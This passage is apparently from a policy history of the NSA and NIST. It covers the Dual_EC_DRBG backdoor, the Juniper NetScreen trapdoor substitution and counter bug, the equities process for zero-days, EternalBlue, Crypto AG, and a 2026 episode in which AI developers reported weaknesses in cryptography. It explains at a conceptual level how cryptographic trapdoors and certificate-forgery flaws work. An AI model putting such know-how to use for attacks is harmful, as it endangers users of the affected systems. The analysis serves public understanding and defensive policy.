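NIST also asked its outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to find out what had gone wrong. The committee recruited seven experts, including Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA method, and Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers. They read NIST's documents, questioned its staff and wrote individual reports, which the committee drew together in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). The committee found "several shortcomings and procedural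 weaknesses" and recommended that NIST hire more experts, work more openly and hold competitions where appropriate. It said NIST could still ask for the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess that advice and reject it when necessary. Rivest wanted the two agencies to put all their communications about standards in writing and make them public.

The reviewers judged that NIST had reconstructed events in good faith, as thoroughly as its records and the time allowed. But the records were poor, and Kelsey said that old drafts, minutes and internal analyses were often hard to find. The review did not cover the NSA's own processes, so the reviewers could explain how NIST had come to approve the algorithm but not what the NSA had intended.

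Kelsey's explanation was that NIST had relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked, and that the small group editing the standard had ignored or played down outside criticism. The algorithm also had a champion on the ANSI committee, and members wanted existing products to comply with the standard. NIST was used to companies pushing technology they held patents on, but not to participants trying to weaken a standard. Kostyuk and Landau wrote more bluntly that NIST had not expected the NSA to act as an adversary. NIST later tightened its rules, but Kelsey thought new procedures would mostly not be enough without more independent expertise and a different relationship with the NSA.

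### How intruders took over Juniper's generator

Juniper Networks, an American company, sold NetScreen devices that organisations used to encrypt traffic between their offices. In 2008 it added Dual_EC_DRBG to the devices' operating system, ScreenOS. It apparently did so at the request of the Department of Defense, according to a 2021 Bloomberg investigation that Kostyuk and Landau cite.

Juniper replaced the NSA's Q with one of its own and designed the software to pass Dual_EC's output through a second generator so that eavesdroppers would never see the raw numbers that the trapdoor requires. In 2013, after the Snowden articles, Juniper cited both precautions to reassure its customers.

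By then intruders had already broken into the company's code and, in 2012, replaced Juniper's Q with a different point. If they made the new point by multiplying P by a secret number of their choice, they had a working trapdoor. The change did not disrupt the devices, because each one generates its own random numbers, which don't need to match another device's. A NetScreen device with the new Q could still connect to one with the old Q, and its numbers looked just as random. Juniper unknowingly distributed the altered software to its customers.

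Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that an internal review had found unauthorised code, and it released a patch that restored its original Q. It had also found a hidden master password that let an outsider log in to some devices as an administrator. The following month it said it would remove Dual_EC_DRBG altogether.

The second generator should have blocked the attack, but it had never worked. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016), Stephen Checkoway and another group of colleagues showed that two parts of the program used the same counter. The first fetched 32 bytes from Dual_EC_DRBG and left the counter at 32. The second was supposed to run these bytes through the other generator, but it was set to stop when the counter reached 32, so it never ran and the device sent out the raw bytes.

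The 2008 release had also lengthened the public random value that each device sent when setting up a connection, from 20 bytes to 32. The longer value gave an eavesdropper a complete 30-byte block of output and two bytes of the next block to check a guess against. The researchers installed their own Q on a real NetScreen device and decrypted a connection using only a recording of that connection. They couldn't tell whether the 2008 mistakes were deliberate. Either way, anyone who knew the secret behind Juniper's original Q could have decrypted traffic from 2008 onwards, and Juniper never showed how it had generated that Q.

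Bloomberg attributed the 2012 change to a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, relying partly on unnamed people involved in Juniper's investigation. If that is right, a foreign state used an NSA-designed algorithm to spy on an American company's customers.

The case refutes the NOBUS ("nobody but us") argument for this kind of trapdoor, which was that only the NSA could benefit as long as one number stayed secret and nobody could calculate it. As far as anyone knows, both conditions held, but the intruders still exploited the trapdoor by replacing the published constant with one whose secret number they knew.

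Dual_EC_DRBG made the Juniper intruders' work much easier to hide. With an ordinary generator, they would probably have had to add code to leak its state, and a reviewer might have noticed that code. With Dual_EC_DRBG, they only had to replace one unexplained number with another. Someone with the trapdoor could then eavesdrop without touching the device, whereas logging in with a master password leaves traces. A defender of the NSA could still argue, with some force, that people who can rewrite a company's software can plant whatever backdoor they like. The intrusion was Juniper's failure, and the NSA's secret number played no part in it because Juniper had already discarded the NSA's Q.

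### Why NIST kept much of its standing

Kostyuk and Landau interviewed cryptographers, engineers and officials to find out why cryptographers continued to work with NIST after it had approved a backdoored algorithm. They found that most of the international research community had returned to working with NIST within a few years. When NIST asked for encryption methods that could resist quantum computers, it received 82 submissions from 25 countries.

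One reason was the trust NIST had built before the scandal. It had chosen the Advanced Encryption Standard through an open competition in which researchers from around the world attacked one another's designs. Only one of the 15 entries had solely American authors, and the winners were Belgian. NIST chose a new hash function in much the same way. Steve Lipner, a former Microsoft security executive, thought of Dual_EC_DRBG as something that had happened to NIST rather than something it had caused.

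NIST's response also helped. It admitted its mistakes in public and made its process more transparent, and by 2019 it had more than three times as many cryptographers as when it approved the algorithm. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who had served on the 2014 review, thought NIST was doing its best in a difficult situation. Daniel Bernstein remained doubtful because he thought NIST issued standards too quickly for proper examination, and he didn't believe it had closed every private channel to the NSA.

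Self-interest also mattered, because companies around the world adopt NIST's standards. "If NIST chooses my algorithm," one senior cryptographer told Kostyuk and Landau, "then my algorithm is used all over the world."

There was also no obvious replacement. The European Union had the experts, but several European cryptographers said that Germany, France and Britain had opposed a joint effort. Other countries distrusted Chinese and Russian standards because of those governments' surveillance. Japan's recommendations had little influence abroad, and the volunteer groups that write internet protocols couldn't run such large competitions.

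This may show less trust than it appears to. Landau and Kostyuk interviewed Lipner while he chaired a federal board that advised NIST, and Landau had served on the same board. Researchers may also have taken part because an open competition lets them check the results for themselves, or because no other competition offered the same reward. One European researcher relied on NIST simply because US allies hadn't seen its standards as a significant threat.

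The scandal also cast doubt on work that was probably sound. The NSA had generated a set of elliptic curves that NIST recommended in 1997. It published the seeds for the randomly chosen curves so that anyone could repeat the calculation. Some cryptographers began to question the curves after 2013, and standards groups considered replacing them, although nobody had found a weakness in them by 2022. Google settled on Curve25519, which Bernstein had designed without the NSA's involvement, and Microsoft's product teams followed.

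## How the government decides whether to fix a weakness or exploit it

The weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG appears to have been deliberate, but spies also exploit ordinary programming mistakes. When the NSA finds one, the government has to decide whether to tell the manufacturer, so that the flaw gets fixed, or keep it secret and use it for spying. Officials call this an equities decision, because "equities" is Washington jargon for the interests that different agencies have in the outcome. Security researchers use the term "zero-day" for a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about and so has had zero days to fix.

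### The 2017 charter

For years the NSA made these decisions internally. Dickie George, who handled disclosures to companies from the 1990s until 2011, told Government Technology that anyone at the agency who found a flaw in a product had to report it to a review board. In 2008 and 2009 government working groups drew up a process for all agencies. They put its secretariat in the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, according to EPIC. Jason Healey writes in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that President Obama made disclosure the default in January 2014, so an agency that wanted to keep a flaw secret had to argue for doing so.

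In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA hacking tools, and critics demanded to know why the agency had kept the flaws behind them. Dark Reading presents the charter that the White House published in November 2017 as a response to those demands. Under the charter, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process works like this:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, unknown to the public, submits it to the secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
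2. The secretariat, which the NSA runs, tells the other agencies within one business day. Those with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, their experts have seven business days to find a compromise.
4. If the experts fail, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to inform the manufacturer within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

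The board has ten members: the CIA, the White House budget office, the office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. The NSA takes part through the Department of Defense, so the civilian departments could outvote the intelligence agencies. A former official quoted in the Lincoln Daily News described Homeland Security as often the most vigorous "dove". But the NSA runs the secretariat, and it probably knows more about many of the flaws than the other participants do.

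The board considers how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value to spies and police, and considers whether they could get the same information another way. It also considers the effects on American companies and foreign relations. The charter has no formula for combining all this, and the ACLU summed up the government's answer as "it depends". The board can also compromise, for example by telling users how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

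Several exceptions narrow the process. Sensitive operations and agreements with foreign partners or contractors can restrict disclosure. An agency reports flaws covered by these restrictions only to the board's chair, under rules in a classified annex. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone but did not buy the technical details, and then said it had nothing to submit. Healey thinks the FBI should have told Apple about the flaw. Agencies also don't have to submit flaws they found before February 2010, or products that have no security features.

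Under a separate rule for encryption, an agency that finds a flaw in a cryptographic function the NSA has certified or approved must report it to the NSA, which is then responsible for submitting it for review. The NSA therefore handles these flaws first, although it has the most to gain of any agency from a weak cipher.

Rob Joyce, the White House official who released the charter, had previously led the NSA's hacking unit. In a White House post, he argued that people needed to see who took part in the process and what they considered before they could have confidence in it. Disclosing a flaw makes it less useful to spies. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes an official as saying that the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities". Lawfare's *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* says that the best policy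 purely for intelligence purposes would usually be to use flaws for as long as possible and disclose as few as possible.

The public still can't compare how many flaws the government discloses with how many it keeps. In 2025, the journalist Kim Zetter reported on the first unclassified count, which showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023 but did not include the number it kept. Ten of the 39 had been through the process in earlier years, which suggests that the yearly reviews sometimes change the outcome.

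### What "91 percent" counted

In *Infographic* (2015), a question-and-answer page, the NSA tried to show that it was not hoarding flaws. It said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products "made and used in the United States". EFF, which was suing for documents about the process, thought the statement needed several caveats.

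The NSA's 91 percent disclosure figure excludes foreign products, even if Americans use them, and any flaw that never reached the review. It also counts a trivial bug the same as one that gives access to every Windows computer. In Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015), the founder of Zerodium, a company that pays hackers for zero-days, similarly said that some flaws matter much more than others.

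The figure also doesn't show when the NSA disclosed the flaws. Current and former officials told reporters that the agency often used a flaw for its own attacks before telling the manufacturer (The Japan Times, 2015). Suppose the NSA reviewed 200 flaws, used the 20 most dangerous for three years each, and then disclosed 182 of the 200. It could truthfully report that it had disclosed 91%, even though those 20 flaws had left users exposed for years.

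The 9% of flaws that the NSA didn't disclose included some that manufacturers had fixed before the agency told them about the problem, so the share it deliberately kept secret was smaller than 9%. Without a total, outsiders can't tell how many flaws that was.

### How long does a flaw stay exclusive?

Keeping a flaw secret is safest if the NOBUS assumption is right and nobody else finds it. Two research groups tried to measure how often outsiders do find such flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, draws on a private group's records of more than 200 zero-day exploits, which are programs that take advantage of these flaws. The records cover 2002 to 2016, and the study calls the group BUSBY. After a year, outsiders had typically found and published about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile.

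*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often a second person reported the same serious flaw in Chrome, Firefox, Android or OpenSSL. The first version, in July, put the rate at 15–20%. The October version lowered it to 12.7%, because some of the duplicate reports had come from Google's automatic testing or from the same person reporting twice. The revised rates ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL, whose records were poor, to 21.9% for Android.

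If outsiders find a fraction *r* of secret flaws each year, the chance that a given flaw is still exclusive after *n* years is (1 − r)ⁿ. For seven years at RAND's rate, this gives 0.943⁷, or about 66%. Here are the results for the other rates:

| Yearly rate | Source | Exclusive after 1 year | Exclusive after 7 years | Even odds of losing it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart | 94% | 66% | 12 years |
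| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, revised | 87% | 39% | 5 years |
| 15% | Herr and colleagues, first version, low end | 85% | 32% | 4 years |
| 20% | Herr and colleagues, first version, high end | 80% | 21% | 3 years |

The 66% is probably too high, even on RAND's own evidence. When Ablon and Bogart tracked 127 of the exploits, a quarter were public within about 18 months and half within 5.07 years, which is almost exactly what a 12.7% annual rate predicts. The 5.7% is a median of yearly figures that varied widely, so it understates the effect of bad years. The analysis of the 127 also left out flaws in products that nobody maintains, and those flaws can survive indefinitely.

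Both studies have limitations. Ablon and Bogart could count only the discoveries that became public, but as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out, critics of stockpiling worry about discoveries that stay secret. If Russian intelligence had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, the flaw would still have looked exclusive. Herr and colleagues measured duplicate reports, most of which arrived within weeks, so their figure is not strictly a yearly rate. People also stop reporting a flaw once a patch is out, and criminals rarely report flaws, which pushes the measured rate down. But many of the reported flaws may have been easier to find than the ones spies use.

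Other evidence is more limited. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, the head of Exodus Intelligence, which sells zero-days, said that in his experience they lasted about a year on average. Outsiders had already found one of five serious flaws (20%) in one leak of NSA tools, but Herr and colleagues warn against relying on such a small sample.

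Even the lowest rate matters when an agency holds many zero-days. Fortune (2016) reported that most of Healey's audience at the 2016 Defcon hacker conference guessed that the NSA held hundreds or more. Healey's own estimate was dozens. If the agency held 50, it should have expected outsiders to discover about three a year at RAND's rate, or six at 12.7%. The chance that outsiders would discover none of the 50 within a year would have been about 5% at the lower rate and 0.1% at the higher one.

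### What AI does to these estimates

All these figures predate AI that can search software for flaws by itself. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that by 13 November 2026, more than 100,000 flaws had been disclosed that year, more than double the total for 2025. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) cites Google's finding that half of the flaws discovered by AI let an attacker run their own code on someone else's computer.

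If outsiders now found each secret flaw twice as quickly as before, the chance of exclusivity would be squared, so the seven-year figure would fall from 66% to 44% at RAND's rate, and from 39% to 15% at 12.7%. This is only an illustration, because a doubling in total disclosures doesn't mean that outsiders are finding the particular flaws the NSA holds. Many of the new ones are in software of little interest to spies. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes finding a critical flaw in six hours with two free AI models and no coding experience, but it was in a WordPress add-on used by about 40,000 sites.

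The effect may also be larger. Ablon and Bogart noted that even deeply buried flaws could have a high rate of rediscovery if researchers looked for them with the same techniques. Thousands of people now run the same few AI models on the same popular programs. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic's Mythos model found 90 critical bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. If the NSA had kept one of those bugs secret for years, someone else would have known about it by the end of that month.

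AI can find new flaws for the NSA too, which makes each old one easier to replace and weakens the case for keeping it secret. But manufacturers can run the same searches, and *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that government hackers could end up with fewer exploits.

The large number of flaws found by AI also makes disclosure less effective. Microsoft's engineers were receiving bugs from Mythos faster than they could fix them, so another report from the NSA might have had to wait. The government has set up a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to coordinate the repair of flaws found by AI. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that Gold Eagle's promises were overblown, though it might help organisations decide what to patch first.

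A board that debates flaws one at a time will struggle with this volume. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, fewer than half the number of critical bugs that Mythos found in one Microsoft product in a month. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the process for keeping flaws has to change. Michael Daniel helped run that process as Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. AI companies have also privately reported weaknesses in encryption itself, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) asks whether the NSA already knew about them.

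### Two repairs: SHA-0 and the Windows certificate flaw

In 1993 NIST published a hash function, now known as SHA-0, that the NSA had designed. It turns a message of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint, and digital signature software signs the fingerprint instead of the whole message. An attacker who finds a collision, meaning two messages with the same fingerprint, can get someone to sign the harmless one and then attach the signature to the other. Finding a collision by trial and error would take about 2⁸⁰ attempts.

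The NSA soon discovered a weakness, and in 1995 NIST issued a corrected version, SHA-1. Both versions expand 16 words of the message into 80 by combining earlier words. In SHA-0, each new word is

wₜ = wₜ₋₃ ⊕ wₜ₋₈ ⊕ wₜ₋₁₄ ⊕ wₜ₋₁₆.

XOR works on each bit position separately, so if an attacker changes only the third bit of some words, the changes stay in the third position and are much easier to cancel out later. SHA-1 rotates each new word by one place, which spreads the changes across positions.

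The NSA didn't explain the weakness in SHA-0. In 1998 two French cryptographers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, published an attack on it that needed about 2⁶¹ steps, roughly 500,000 times fewer than trial and error. The attack didn't work on SHA-1, for which nobody produced a collision until 2017. As with DES, the NSA had protected the public from an attack that outsiders didn't yet know about.

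The agency probably gave up little by making the repair, because a weak hash function doesn't let anyone read encrypted messages. But it can help spies break into computers. Flame, an espionage program that the *Washington Post* attributed to the United States and Israel in 2012, used a collision in an older hash function to make its code look like a Microsoft update.

The second repair came in January 2020, when Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw, CVE-2020-0601, that the NSA had reported. When Windows checks a website's identity or the origin of a program, it relies on a certificate signed by a trusted authority. The authority has a private number *k* and a public key Q = kG, where G is a standard point on an elliptic curve. Windows checked that the public key matched a trusted authority's, but not that the certificate used the standard G.

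An attacker could therefore submit a certificate that used Q itself as the starting point. Since 1 × Q = Q, the matching private key was 1. The attacker never had to find *k*, and Windows accepted the forged signatures as the authority's.

The NSA let Microsoft credit it publicly for the first time for reporting a flaw in Windows. OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* describes the praise for the agency's shift towards defence, but is more sceptical. Outsiders cannot tell from one announced disclosure what other flaws the NSA was keeping, or whether it had used this one first. Disclosure was still the right decision, because the flaw was so simple to exploit that outsiders published working attacks within days of the patch, and the US military used Windows too.

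### Two secrets kept: EternalBlue and Crypto AG

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network. In May 2017 the *Washington Post* reported, citing former officials, that the agency had used it for more than five years. Some NSA staff had thought the flaw too dangerous to keep secret, but one former employee called the intelligence the tool produced "unreal".

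After learning of the theft, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, which encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts. The US government blamed North Korea.

In the NSA's defence, the victims had had two months to install the patch. But many organisations take longer than that, and some were running old versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. If the agency had disclosed the flaw on finding it, the victims would have had years. Because the intelligence gained from the flaw remains secret, outsiders cannot judge whether it was worth the damage.

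The NSA lost this flaw to theft, a risk that rediscovery rates don't measure. At a rate of 12.7% a year, a flaw has about an even chance of going five years without being rediscovered, and there is no public evidence that an outsider found this one independently. A thief can also take many tools at once, whereas outside researchers usually find flaws one by one.

An agency can also reveal a tool by using it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group, which other researchers have linked to China, had used versions of NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers' leak. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after observing an NSA attack.

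Crypto AG's secret lasted for decades. Using a leaked CIA history, the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported in 2020 that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought this Swiss maker of cipher machines in 1970 for $5.75 million. The NSA helped to design ciphers that the owners could break, and the company sold machines to more than 120 countries. The BND left in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018.

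NOBUS was more plausible here because foreign governments, not American banks and hospitals, bought the machines. The secret designs were also harder for outsiders to study. But the operation harmed others. The two agencies read the messages of allies such as Italy and Spain, and in 1992 Iran jailed a Crypto AG salesman for nine months, though he knew nothing about the scheme.

Dual_EC_DRBG used a similar idea, but in a public standard that American companies built into their products, which removed most of these protections. The equities process would not necessarily have caught either case, because its charter covers flaws the government learns about and has no clear procedure for weaknesses the government creates.

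### One agency or two?

The President's Review Group recommended in 2013 that the NSA's defensive office, the Information Assurance Directorate, become a separate agency within the Department of Defense. Instead, the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, announced in February 2016 that he would merge the directorate with the signals intelligence staff. The merger abolished the directorate, which had housed the equities secretariat.

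In October 2019 Rogers's successor, General Paul Nakasone, opened a Cybersecurity Directorate to give defence its own leader and a more public role again. It reported the Windows flaw within months. But the directorate is part of the NSA, so its head answers to the same director as the people who collect intelligence.

Apart from the overlap in skills, Rogers's reason for merging the two sides was that they often studied the same networks. An analyst who watches Chinese hackers at work can warn the companies they are attacking, and the warning may arrive sooner if it doesn't have to pass between agencies. A separate defensive agency might also lose its best engineers and much of its access to secrets, leaving it as dependent on the NSA as NBS was in the 1970s.

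A company that reports a flaw to the NSA has to trust a director who also oversees people who might want to exploit that flaw. The NSA's defensive staff may also hesitate to argue for disclosure against colleagues who influence their promotions. In a separate agency, they could argue openly and appeal to a different boss. But the new agency could argue only about flaws it knew of, and the NSA would still decide which ones to submit to the board. Homeland Security already has a vote on the board and has the same problem.

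Germany created a separate information security agency, the BSI, in 1991, partly from a cipher office of the BND, its foreign intelligence service. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA, but its chief executive chairs the committee that oversees GCHQ's decisions on whether to disclose flaws or exploit them. The NSA could copy the British arrangement without splitting in two, by giving the head of its Cybersecurity Directorate the power to see every flaw the agency finds and to take any of them to the board that makes those decisions for the US government.

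## The NSA's work with AI developers and the 2026 dispute over cryptography research

### The AI Security Center

General Nakasone, who opened the Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019, also started an AI Security Center shortly before he left the NSA. He announced it on 28 September 2023 and warned that America's lead in AI "should not be taken for granted", according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). The centre would bring together AI security work from across the agency. According to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, its purpose is to develop best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks with companies, national laboratories, universities and some foreign partners.

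The NSA has since renamed it the Super Intelligence Security Center, following the current administration's habit of writing "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI. The centre's web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, defines its subject as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". An attacker might make a model learn the wrong thing by slipping false material into its training data, or trick it into revealing a user's confidential files. The centre also covers model theft. Much of its public work is written advice, such as the guidance on securing AI training data that the NSA released with other agencies in May 2025.

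The centre's stated mission covers national security systems and the companies that supply the military, which is the usual scope of the NSA's defensive work. But the same page gives a goal of defending "the Nation's SI", which could include any American developer. For a developer, the main attraction is what the NSA learns by spying, such as which employees a foreign intelligence service hopes to recruit. A company can hire good security engineers, but it can't intercept that service's messages.

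### Testing models before release

In June 2026 the White House ordered national security agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, so that the government could tell which models needed closer scrutiny. Companies take part voluntarily. The NSA has a key role in the programme, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

On 27 August the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Bethesda, Maryland, that the NSA wanted "access to all the models" on the market. He said it was talking to several developers, particularly those with the most advanced systems. He did not name the companies or confirm whether any had let the NSA use an unreleased model (Bennet, *Tim Kosiba*, 2026). He promised that people would check the models' output to keep the agency within the law.

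Kosiba's request combined two purposes, testing models for dangerous abilities and quickly acquiring the best ones for the NSA's own work, which includes breaking codes. The form of access therefore matters to a developer. If the agency uses a service the developer hosts, the developer can keep some control over how the agency uses the model and can cut off access. If the agency runs the model on government computers, the developer may be unable to tell whether analysts are testing it, defending a network with it or using it to spy.

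The testing may also be less voluntary than it sounds. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He didn't name the models or his sources, or explain what legal power the government had used. A developer might withdraw a model because officials persuaded it that the model was dangerous, or because it feared losing government contracts. His report doesn't show which happened, and the two would be very different kinds of regulation.

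VandeHei approved of the NSA's involvement, arguing that no other federal agency had the skills and staff both to attack top models in tests and to handle a sudden encryption crisis. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian body within NIST that tests AI models, has its own expertise but lacks the NSA's many codebreakers.

### The discoveries and the pause

The crisis VandeHei had in mind had begun in private some months earlier, when researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, were testing unreleased models and found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported these to the government. In their joint account, which Anthropic published on 5 December, the companies withheld the exact dates and wrote only that the discoveries came "in recent months" (Anthropic, 2026).

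According to VandeHei, the administration and the companies had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause the work.

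Most public detail about the pause comes from a Reuters story of 6 December, which Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request.

| Company | What the sources said | The company's response to Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In a holding pattern since October, according to one source | None |
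| Google | Effectively at a standstill since November | None |
| OpenAI | Paused, with no starting date given | Pointed to the joint statement of 5 December and declined further comment |

Other outlets had already reported parts of this, as Constantin (2026) describes in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*. The Information first reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from codebreaking mathematics. The *New York Times* then reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped such work because the NSA wanted them to. The NSA probably did make the request, since the outlets agree, although their unnamed sources may overlap. It is less certain that every company fully complied. Reuters' sources said that all three had paused, but VandeHei wrote that it was unclear if all did.

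Reuters described a request, which nobody has published, but some commentators have gone further. Soghoian wrote that the NSA had "already shut down" the research, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, treated the Reuters story as confirmation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to acknowledging the request when he said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such research and "who sees what when".

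The extent of the pause is also unclear. On 30 November, when the pause had supposedly lasted at least a month, Anthropic published new research on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Several new encryption standards depend on the difficulty of finding particular points in such a grid. Anthropic may have finished the work before the pause, or the pause may have covered only attacks on older kinds of encryption.

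Anthropic had shown the lattice results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them. It wrote that the results had no practical consequences for today's security but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The outside group also found no threat to cryptography in use. Anthropic and OpenAI later said that the undisclosed weaknesses were unrelated to this work.

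### What the government told the public

On 2 December the NSA advised owners of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, encryption and signature methods designed to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so the government had already planned to replace them. The NSA now gave the additional reason that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use.

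The same day, the NSA issued a calmer statement with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian organisations defend themselves. NIST (2026) published its own short statement late on 3 December, and the two companies followed on 5 December.

| Who and when | Their assessment of the threat | What they left out |
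|---|---|---|
| NSA alone, 2 December | The discoveries and quantum computing pose a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information | The affected algorithms, the companies' names and the cost of an attack |
| White House cyber office, NSA and CISA, 2 December | No "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography | The same details |
| NIST, 3 December | Confidence in the post-quantum standards, but a need to reconsider how long older methods will last | The affected algorithms and any clear reference to the private discoveries |
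| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | No immediate threat to the public and no effect on NIST's post-quantum standards | The affected algorithms, their methods, the dates and any pause in research |

The NSA's two assessments can both be right. The agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this problem. Let *x* be the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the number of years before its owner switches to new encryption, and *z* the number of years before an attacker can break the old kind. The owner has a problem if

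x + y > z.

If an embassy switches to new encryption at the end of 2030 and its messages must stay secret for 25 years, the old encryption has to resist attack until the end of 2055, because a spy may record a message on the last day the embassy uses it. An attack that becomes practical in 2040 is no immediate threat, but it would still expose 15 years' worth of messages that should have stayed secret for longer.

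Digital signatures cause a different problem. Many devices install an update only if it has a valid signature, and the maker may have built the method for checking signatures permanently into the hardware. If someone breaks that method in 2035, they can sign malicious updates for every such device still in service. The NSA therefore told buyers to insist on quantum-resistant signatures now, because the only fix later may be to replace the equipment.

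The official timetable had been much slower. In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 to speed up the transition, but Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that it gave agencies until 2035 to finish. For the most important systems, it set deadlines of 2030 for exchanging keys and 2031 for signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Those plans indicate how seriously they take the discoveries better than their careful wording does, although a young software company can replace its encryption more easily than an army can replace its radios.

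The NIST statement was the least helpful. NIST is responsible for the civilian standards, so companies would normally look to it for advice. It said it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its new standards, but this seems to refer to the published lattice research. NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring the older methods. Soghoian complains that NIST didn't link to its statement from its home page or news pages, and that the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, has been the most useful source of technical information.

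### Which encryption is affected?

Without an official answer, experts have tried to work it out from the NSA's guidance and private conversations. In the guidance, the NSA tells operators of national security systems to find and remove several methods that the government hasn't approved for those systems. Some of these are common in websites, software signatures and cryptocurrencies. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the programming language Go, inferred from the list that someone may have found a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, the NIST curve that also appeared in Dual_EC_DRBG, was broken.

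Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that the government had briefed his company. He called the matter serious and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. But in its guidance, the NSA suggests larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that can't switch yet. It would hardly suggest this if it thought larger RSA keys were about to fail. The guidance therefore fits Valsorda's theory better, but Prince may just have been cautious.

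The list itself is weak evidence, because the NSA could have issued much the same one as routine housekeeping. As Matishak and Martin point out, the agency didn't say that anyone had broken the listed methods, and none of them is approved for national security systems anyway. Rob Joyce, the former NSA official who released the equities charter, thought people were reading too much into the advice.

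Even if Schneier's source is right, "broken" can mean several things. Cryptographers call a method broken when someone finds an attack that is faster than it should be, even if nobody could afford to carry it out. Breaking P-256 should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. The table shows what a shortcut would mean for an imaginary computer that performs a billion billion steps a second:

| Steps needed | Time to break one key |
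|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸, the expected strength | 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | 14 days |

An attack needing 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be a major mathematical result but impractical to carry out, while one needing 2⁸⁰ would be an emergency, at least for targets worth that much computing. The companies reportedly believe they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power. This suggests something more serious than a purely theoretical result, but it leaves unclear how much computing an attack would need.

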